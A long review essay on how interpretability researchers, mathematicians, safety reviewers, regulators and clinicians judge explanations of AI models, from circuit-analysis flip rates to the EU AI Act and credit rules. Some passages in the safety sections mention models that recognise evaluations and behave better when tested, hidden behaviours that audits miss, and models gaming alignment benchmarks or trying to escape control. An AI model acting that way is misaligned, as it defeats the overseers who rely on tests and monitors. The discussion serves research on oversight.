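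### Variation from the analysis itself

Two analysts can also disagree because their samples differ. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux and two colleagues point out that a different sample of inputs, or a different rule for selecting components, can produce a different circuit from the same model. A search program averages each component's importance score over the sample, then applies the rule to decide which components to keep. Yet researchers seldom report any uncertainty.

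Results for individual features can change even when the average is stable. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small feature dictionaries with three random seeds and checked which known features each one recovered. For 55% of the features, whether the feature was recovered depended on the seed, although an average measure of recovery changed by at most 0.0054. They did not test real language models.

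Neuroscientists have measured this kind of disagreement by giving many research groups the same brain scans and the same question, and the groups reached different results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did something similar for circuits, comparing combinations of settings instead of research groups. It used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues had studied.

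Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance. The plan had 18,480 combinations of options, but one of the seven methods for ranking connections crashed every time, which left 15,840. A fixed program then classified each circuit as lying mainly in early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. It put the result in a short statement of the sort a company might file with a regulator.

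Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement. Mahale discarded the rest because no circuit met the threshold for the chosen measure of performance. This removed 0.3% of the combinations that used comprehensiveness, but 63% to 78% of those that used each of the other three measures. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

To measure disagreement, Mahale calculated the flip rate, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements:

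F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

N is the number of combinations, and n_c is the number that gave statement c. Suppose three of five analysts say "early layers" and two say "late layers". The sum of n_c(n_c − 1) is 3·2 + 2·1 = 8, and N(N − 1) is 20, so F = 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. This means 60% of pairs disagree, even though a majority of the analysts gave the same answer.

The flip rate in the study was 73.2% (95% interval 72.5 to 73.8%). The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts it and came from 28.5%.

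Agreeing on one setting in advance would not have helped much:

| Setting that all analysts share | Options tested | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| Replacement for removed parts | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method of ranking connections | 6 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for choosing circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 | 70.9% |
| Version of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
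| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

### How much of the disagreement is about size

The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections, and their size affects the results more than any single setting does. All 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections produced the same statement. The counts imply that this was the most common statement overall, so these circuits provide about two-thirds of its support. But random circuits of that size also all produce a single statement, because they touch every attention head and MLP block in the model, so agreement among such large circuits is very weak evidence.

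Circuit size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. When Mahale pooled all sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than random ones, with a flip rate of 73.2% compared with 67.7%. Between circuits of the same size, the discovered ones disagreed less often, with a flip rate of 27.5% compared with 42.3%, so they carry information about the model.

Mahale also removed size from the statement, leaving only the layers, and again compared circuits of equal size. The flip rate was 27.1% (95% interval 25.5 to 28.6%), still above the 20% limit set in advance. This is a fairer main figure than 73.2%, since two analysts who looked for circuits of very different sizes were not really answering the same question. It may still make the method look too reliable, because it includes the largest circuits, which never produced a flip. When the statement included size, the rates for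 circuits of up to 2,000 connections ranged from 34% to 58%.

The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, with success criteria fixed in advance, but had not run it when the study appeared on 12 August 2026.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

The flip rate would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable parts of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, where the next token should be D, varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits.

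The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but this apparent specialisation came largely from the search. Even repeated searches within one frequency range gave different circuits. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with the others, and swapping activations between rare and common words also worked. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

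Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six networks where ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. The group also warns about a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. This method raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them.

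Mahale replies that the circuits in the GPT-2 study are not interchangeable, because they succeed on different examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

This reply is only partly convincing. Circuits of the least accurate size were right on about 51% of examples, so their successes may be mostly noise, and it is doubtful that they explain the behaviour. Circuits of the most accurate size were right on about 95%. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of examples must agree on at least 90%, however low their kappa. The low kappa shows that the circuits make different mistakes, but they might still be imperfect copies of one mechanism. Moving connections from one circuit to another, as Bayat Makou and colleagues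 did, would test this more directly.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the method fixed, while Mahale mostly changed the method. Both results could be right, but if an early-layer circuit and a late-layer circuit are each enough to produce the behaviour, a filing that names only one of them would mislead its reader.

### Declaring the settings and reporting agreement

Mahale proposes a procedure for anyone who wants to rely on a claim about a circuit:

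1. List the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each.
2. Fix the program that turns a circuit into a statement, and publish it.
3. Run the combinations, and report the flip rate and the share held by the commonest statement.
4. Accept the statement only if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is a tolerance chosen in advance.
5. Report how many combinations produced nothing, separately for each option, and break down any pooled figure by group.

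With a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement would need a share of 80%. In the GPT-2 study, its share was 41.1%. Even the vaguest version, with only two possible values, reached 72.9%.

With this procedure, nobody has to decide which setting is correct, but the list of settings can be manipulated. A company could raise the agreement by adding settings that hardly differ, and a critic could lower it by adding poor ones. An outside party should therefore approve the list before anyone runs the analysis. It would also help to set a minimum accuracy, to exclude circuits that barely perform the task, and to compare only circuits of similar size.

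A statement can be false even when agreement is high. Stander and colleagues got consistent results across 128 networks, but more repetitions would not have shown that a network without cosets passes the same tests. The procedure therefore also needs a control, such as the network that adds modulo 53. To identify the circuit itself, Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search several times and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

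## What researchers and outside safety reviewers accept

Mahale's procedure lets a statement about a circuit pass if 80% of defensible analyses agree on it. Mathematicians would not accept a theorem by this standard, but it might be welcome to a safety reviewer who has to judge a company's model from limited information.

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, trace such differences to people's reasons for wanting an explanation. Developers want to test and debug a system, and theorists want to know how neural networks work, so both groups tend to look inside the model. Users, and people who worry about fairness or the law, care more about what the system does. Preece and colleagues admit that they may be overgeneralising. Their groups are broad enough that mathematicians, verification specialists and interpretability researchers can all want to know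 how a network works and still disagree about what would establish an answer.

### Mathematicians

Mathematicians accept proofs, which referees could read from start to finish until some proofs came to rely on computers. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, recalls the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which required a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. Twelve referees spent four years on it. According to Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer's calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published the proof in 2005.

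The Annals of Mathematics will consider computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems, according to its *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of the proof in the usual way. They may not check every line of the program, but they examine how the mathematicians guarded against errors. The editors suggest handling rounding with interval arithmetic, which computes a range that must contain the true value instead of a single rounded number. (The bound of 0 to 0.8 on the toy network's score came from the same kind of calculation.) The editors also suggest repeating calculations in case the hardware fails, and they want code clear enough for an interested person to confirm that it does what it should.

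Mathematical societies have similar rules. The American Mathematical Society's *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017) states that independent researchers should be able to examine all the relevant calculations. The London Mathematical Society's *Computer Aided Proofs* (2024) requires properly commented code that readers can obtain. The American society adds that each research community "must and should decide its own standards".

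In practice, mathematicians also judge a proof by its plan, whereas a proof checker rejects any proof with a bad step, however good the plan is. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, asks whether mathematicians accept proofs on objective grounds or partly through experience and prejudice, and follows several proofs that turned out to be flawed. Mathematicians could repair them because their overall plan was robust. The PREDICT explanation could be repaired in a similar way, on a smaller scale, because its formula for the effect of diabetes was right and anyone could use it to correct the printed ratios.

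### Correct but not understood

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, a smooth flow can develop a point where the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents had produced the proof in 88 hours. It has 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines in the proof language Lean, written so that a computer could check it. Gamburd, writing soon afterwards, knew of nobody who had read the text in full.

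Gamburd objects to accepting a checked proof in place of an understanding of why the theorem is true. In Gamburd's words, "A certificate shows that the route is not blocked, and nothing else." Gamburd doesn't object to using computers. Haken's and Hales's programs did a huge amount of work, but people had devised the strategies and could explain them to one another. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also used AI and Lean in their work on the problem, but Gamburd regards their proof as understood. Buckmaster could explain its main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

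The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a related test, in which an AI proof passes if its methods come to seem natural in hindsight. The Navier–Stokes proof may still pass, since people can presumably read it. Gamburd is more worried about future proofs that no one could follow in a lifetime. Developers train these systems on whether a proof checker accepts their proofs, and the checker does not assess readability.

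Journals have so far focused on who takes responsibility for a paper. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require a declaration of AI use and human authors who take full responsibility for the paper's correctness. An author could honestly vouch for the correctness of a machine-checked proof without being able to explain it.

Accepting a result is therefore different from accepting an explanation, for AI models too. Checking every input to the modular-addition network, for example, would establish a result without explaining it. An unreadable proof can still be good evidence for a claim that people understand. If a solver needed a million steps to prove that the toy network's score never falls after age 50, the claim would be no harder to understand than if the proof took two lines. Gamburd's objection is strongest when the proof itself is supposed to provide the understanding.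 Even when it isn't, somebody has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the checker can't determine whether it matches what people wanted to prove.

### Formal-methods researchers

Researchers in formal methods, who prove that software and hardware meet their specifications, accept either a guarantee that covers every input in a declared domain or a counterexample. They care a great deal about never giving a false guarantee, and their annual contest for neural-network verifiers heavily penalizes wrong answers. The score depends on the answers, not on whether a person could follow the reasoning, so Gamburd's complaint would matter little there.

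They distrust samples because a claim can hold on every input tested and fail on the next. With neural networks, they also have to consider people who deliberately search for failures. Preece and colleagues give the example of adversarial images, which an attacker changes as little as possible to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Random testing is unlikely to find such an image even if one exists close to every photograph in the test set. Hadad and colleagues therefore wanted circuits to match their models throughout a region around each image.

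A proof needs a precise specification, which is hard to write for an explanation. Preece and colleagues called it an open question how to specify formally what a deep neural network is supposed to do. Nobody has formally specified what counts as a name, so a strict formal-methods researcher would say that "this head detects names" isn't yet a claim. An interpretability researcher might reply that it is the claim people care about, and that a guarantee about quotation marks, like Somani's, is a poor substitute.

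### Machine-learning and interpretability researchers

Researchers who work on large models usually accept experiments as evidence, especially comparisons. They compare the damage from removing a component with the damage from removing a random one, or they show that a new method beats older ones on a benchmark. In a typical example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Their work appeared in *Circuits Updates*, a series of web posts from Anthropic's interpretability team.

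A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output number changes when each internal number changes slightly. The original lens averages these tables over many positions in text, but some positions are very noisy and distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted the activations into clusters, fitted a separate Jacobian to each, and learned how much weight to give each cluster, which in practice mostly discards the bad ones. As evidence, they report that the new lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions on the team's own evaluations. They also released their code and a public demonstration.

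The team asks readers to treat such posts like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. A mathematician would find no theorem in this post, and a formal-methods researcher would ask which inputs the improvement covers. Interpretability researchers can still use it because they can run the code and quickly check whether the lens helps with their own model.

Much of the field's work appears outside journals. In their survey, Barez and colleagues colour representative citations orange for formally published work and green for work without peer review, and they describe the field's standards as still evolving. Some standards have become stricter. Many researchers would no longer accept a saliency map or a high description score without a control such as a random network. But even a well-controlled benchmark mainly ranks methods. When two explanations of the same network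 both pass, researchers need another reason to choose between them.

### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long argued about what makes one theory better than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns their answers into criteria for explanations of neural networks. It defines explanatory virtues as properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and explanatory values as the properties researchers look for in practice. With this distinction, one can say that a community accepts an explanation for bad reasons, which is hard to do if verification only means acceptance by an audience.

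Some of the virtues concern data. An explanation is accurate if it gives a high probability to the data researchers used to develop it, and fruitful if it does the same for new data. It has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation if it accounts for several observations together better than one at a time:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · …)],

where E is the explanation and the x's are observations. Suppose one explanation is that two neurons always fire together, on half of all inputs. It gives a probability of 1/2 to both firing on a particular input. Each neuron separately also has a probability of 1/2, and multiplying these gives 1/4. The ratio is 2, so the co-explanation is one bit (using logarithms to base 2). An explanation that treats the neurons as independent, each firing half the time, scores zero.

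Other virtues concern the explanation itself. It should be consistent and simple, and ideally it should appeal to general laws about neural networks. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want it to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve

log P(data | E) − complexity of E.

The rule that each year above 50 adds 0.02 to the toy network's score fails at age 30. Adding "except that the score at 30 is 0.4" would fix that case, but age 31 would need another exception. The patched rule is easy to improve, because replacing age − 50 with its absolute value makes the rule shorter and removes the need for exceptions.

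This formula is not fully precise, because there are several ways to measure complexity and they can rank explanations differently. An explanation that predicts exact numbers also needs a stated tolerance, because otherwise it gives zero probability to results that differ even slightly.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four kinds of method and find compact proofs promising because they take many of the virtues into account. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity, general laws and the ability to connect different observations. They use the dispute over the card-shuffling networks as one motivating case and regard its two explanations as inconsistent. But Wu and colleagues later found both patterns in the same neurons, so choosing the more virtuous explanation would have left out part of the mechanism. The combined account does better at connecting observations. Simplicity is a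 more doubtful guide, because a trained network may well contain a complicated or redundant mechanism where a simple one would do.

### Judging explanations by their use

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness in a practical task as one kind of fruitfulness. Two leading teams have since made usefulness their main concern. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to trying to solve problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The change is striking because some of the people who announced it had worked on modular addition, the card-shuffling networks and head 10.7 of GPT-2 small.

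Since nobody can test a safety method on a future system, the team uses proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that resemble the expected ones. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discussed an example in which Anthropic researchers altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware that it was being evaluated. This is useful because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. To judge such a method, researchers need to know whether it changes the behaviour and whether something simpler would work as well, but they don't need a full account of the circuit.

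Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful, such as attacking real computer systems. The team's tools for translating internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

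The usual reply is that success on a proxy may not carry over to the real problem. Barez and colleagues list this "proxy fidelity problem" as an open question for the field. For example, AuditBench's best tool did much better on the models trained on documents than on the others, so testing it only on the first group would have greatly overestimated its performance on the rest.

Practical success is also weak evidence for the explanation behind a tool, since an intervention can work through a mechanism other than the one proposed, as Liu and Chen showed. An engineer may not care why a tool works, but if it stops working on the next model, a correct explanation would help the engineer find out why. Complete explanations have proved hard to produce, so the shift toward judging tools by their usefulness is reasonable, provided that people don't treat every useful tool as a discovery about the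 model.

### Outside safety reviewers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assesses whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions about risk. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes the headings "adequacy of information" and "analytical rigor". METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

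Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through eight main claims that the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, was low. One claim is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. To support this claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment.

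In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the alignment training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

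Evidence from model internals did not decide the matter. None of the eight main claims describes a mechanism inside a model, and METR gave most weight to limited capability, which evaluators can judge largely from behaviour. Internal evidence might be most useful for the question METR found unsettled, which is whether a model has aims that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Nanda, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), thinks that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but that "failure to do so tells us little."

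A calculation with AuditBench's numbers shows why. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that an auditor finds it 58% of the time, which was the success rate of the best tool, and never raises a false alarm. A positive result would then settle the question. After a negative result, the probability of a hidden behaviour would be

0.1 · 0.42 / (0.1 · 0.42 + 0.9) = 0.045,

or 4.5%. The audit has roughly halved the risk, which is worth something but is a long way from ruling it out.

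The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate. It argues that such evaluators can examine evidence it can't publish because criminals or competitors might use it.

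METR's next reviews, in November, covered the use of AI to speed up AI research. With much more information, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Such a review wouldn't count as proof under the American Mathematical Society's rule that independent researchers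 should be able to examine the calculations.

More access may not be enough for outside reviewers. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment benchmarks may just have learned to game them. Cotra thinks that talk of "auditing" is therefore premature, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect.

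| Community | Evidence it accepts | Usual objection to other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | A proof that experts can examine, increasingly with a computer check | The result may be correct, but nobody understands why |
| Formal-methods researchers | A guarantee for every input in a declared domain, or a counterexample | A sample can miss the input that breaks the claim |
| Machine-learning and interpretability researchers | Ablations, controls, comparisons with baselines and, increasingly, practical results | The proof covers only a toy model or a tiny domain |
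| Outside safety reviewers | Several kinds of evidence about risk, including unpublished material | Finding no problem doesn't show that there isn't one |

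## What regulators, clinicians and affected people accept

METR's staff can read a company's unpublished documents and question its engineers, while someone whose loan application a bank rejects usually gets only a letter. American and European laws require explanations, but they specify what an explanation must contain in much more detail than how to check that it is true.

### The European Union's AI Act

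The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, these include scoring people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it, from its deployer, such as a bank that uses it.

*Annex IV* of the EU AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must include in its technical documentation. Under point 2(b), the provider must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and how much the different parameters matter. Under point 2(e), it must also assess which technical measures would help deployers interpret the system's outputs. *Article 13* requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements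 in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, the people who oversee the system should be able to understand its limits, interpret its outputs correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. *Article 86* gives some affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the wording of these four provisions alone but postponed most of them.

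| Provision | Audience | What they must receive | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, 2(b) and 2(e) | Authorities and the bodies that certify products | The system's general logic, and an assessment of aids to interpretation | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Deployers | A system whose output they can interpret | Same |
| Article 14 | Human overseers | The means to understand, interpret and question outputs | Same |
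| Article 86 | Affected people | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

People may be unable to rely on Article 86 until December 2027, despite its earlier start date, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems don't apply until then. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that it may therefore have limited effect,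 since EU data protection law already contains an equivalent right.

None of these provisions prescribes a method of explanation. A provider could describe a model's general logic with a formula, a circuit or a few paragraphs of prose. The rules on testing are more specific. Point 2(g) of Annex IV requires the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with the Act's other requirements, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Since the other requirements include Article 13, an authority could reasonably ask how the provider measured whether deployers can interpret the outputs. But a deployer might interpret an output confidently using an inaccurate explanation, and Annex IV doesn't specifically require a test for that. Technical standards might fill the gap, but they are late, which is one of the reasons the EU gave for moving the dates.

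The documentation must give authorities enough information, in a clear form, to assess whether the system complies, although smaller companies may use a simplified version. Mahale wrote the statements in the GPT-2 study to fit these provisions. Because the statements depend on the analyst's settings, an authority has good reason to want a second analysis.

The 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office demand access to certain systems and explanations of them, question a company's staff during an inspection, appoint outside experts, and fine companies for misleading answers. These powers cover AI systems on very large online platforms and many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. A person who receives an explanation under Article 86 has none of these powers, so if they doubt it, they have to persuade an authority or a court to look further.

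### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that data protection law entitles someone in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data to reach the result.

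The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €3,000 higher and their debts the same.

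Such a statement is a counterfactual claim about one run of the model. It is easy to test by changing the income, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes, but the applicant can't do this without access to the model. The Court partly dealt with this problem when it considered trade secrets. A company that says the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The applicant therefore gets a version she can understand, and the authority or court can examine the details.

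The ruling doesn't specify how precise the explanation has to be. A model may approve the applicant at €3,000 more but reject her at €4,000 more if another rule then applies, and a single what-if statement would not show this.

### Credit and banking in the United States

In the United States, a rule called Regulation B requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and these must be factors that the scoring system used. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. However, according to the official commentary on the rule, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the length was too short.

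The commentary comes closer to prescribing a method than anything in the AI Act. It describes two ways to choose the reasons from a points-based score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The lender then reports the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

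These two methods can give different results. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for credit history. People who just passed averaged 40 and 35, so by the first method the largest shortfall is income, at 20 points. All applicants together averaged 30 and 50, so by the second method the largest shortfall is credit history, also 20 points. Each answer is correct for its baseline, as with the attribution scores for the toy network. Under the commentary, a lender may use either method. A lender that lists several reasons would probably include both factors, but an applicant who is given only the first reason can't tell that another baseline would have changed it.

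The lender's own staff and its supervisors need stronger evidence. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued SR 11-7, guidance in which they asked banks to have each model challenged by people independent of its developers. These reviewers were to examine whether the model's design made sense, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and what it assumed. The guidance did not require a particular explanation method, and a model could pass every comparison with real outcomes even if customers were given the wrong reasons for its decisions.

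*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes decision accuracy, which is whether a system's judgement is right, from explanation accuracy, which is whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgement. A lender could correctly reject an applicant who would have defaulted and still give a false account of why. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues wrote the report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but doesn't regulate lenders.

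Their principles also distinguish an accurate explanation from a "meaningful" one, which its intended audience understands. An explanation can be meaningful without being accurate, and extra detail can make an accurate one harder to use. In their example, a neuroscience professor would describe the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and her own parents. Phillips and colleagues therefore want measures of accuracy to allow for different levels of detail. In 2021 they reported that measures of decision accuracy were well established, but that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy.

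### Clinicians and device regulators

Doctors have to combine a model's output with everything else they know about a patient. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked intensive care and emergency medicine staff what they would need from a model. The clinicians wanted to know which of the patient's data had driven a prediction, mainly so they could compare the prediction with their own judgement when the two disagreed. They also wanted to know when the model was likely to be wrong.

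American law gives makers of clinical software an incentive to explain the basis for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians doesn't count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify for this exemption. If software does count as a device, its maker may have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective, or that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Neither normally requires the maker to explain what happens inside a neural network, though in 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts recommended that makers describe a model's logic when that information is available.

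Some researchers think regulators are right to put performance first. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, argue that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, and the doctor is likely to assume it found what a doctor would have looked for. They recommend validating models thoroughly on varied groups of patients instead. The philosopher Alex London argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

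PREDICT, the New Zealand heart-risk model, performs well in validation. Merry and colleagues report a calibration slope of 0.98, where 1 means that predicted risks rise in step with observed ones. They also report a C-statistic of 0.73, which is roughly the chance that someone who goes on to have an event was given a higher risk than someone who doesn't. But *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) describes a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120. The model puts her five-year risk at 11%. Entering her as not taking the drugs lowers the predicted risk to 8%.

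A doctor who stopped the drugs on this basis could do serious harm, because the gap probably reflects something the model doesn't include, such as earlier high blood pressure. More validation of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the 11% may be an excellent prediction for women like her. The doctor needs an explanation of what the drug term means, and the evidence for it comes from trials and medical knowledge, not from the model's equations.

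Heat maps would not prevent such a mistake. Validation is still the better evidence for the question regulators usually ask first, whether the predictions are good enough to use. A clinical trial can also test whether patients do better when doctors have the model. If it tests the whole process of using the model, it can even detect harm from misunderstandings that nobody predicted. But it can detect this harm only in the decisions it includes, and doctors may later use the model for others.

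### Explanations tested on people

Few researchers seem to test whether their explanations help anyone. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The team removed 16 that were off topic and read the other 237. Of these, 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 0.7% of all the papers found.

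The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search matched words like "human" or "user" followed closely by words like "experiment", "test" or "interview", but "study" wasn't on the list. A paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would count as having no test, as would one that described an experiment with forty radiologists without using the search terms. Suh and colleagues say that even if their search missed nine papers out of ten, the rate would be only 7%. An earlier survey they cite found a rate of about one in five among 300 papers from leading conferences, so the size of the shortage depends heavily on which papers one counts.

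Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part. Others used students instead of the pilots or doctors the system was meant for, or only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which doesn't test whether they understood the explanation.

Explanations look less useful in experiments that measure people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. The AI's advice improved their performance, but they did no better with explanations than when they saw only how confident the AI was. Explanations did make people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

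This problem also affects clinicians. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how their accuracy changed when they saw predictions from an ordinary model or from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to overdiagnose pneumonia in people aged 80 or over.

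| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

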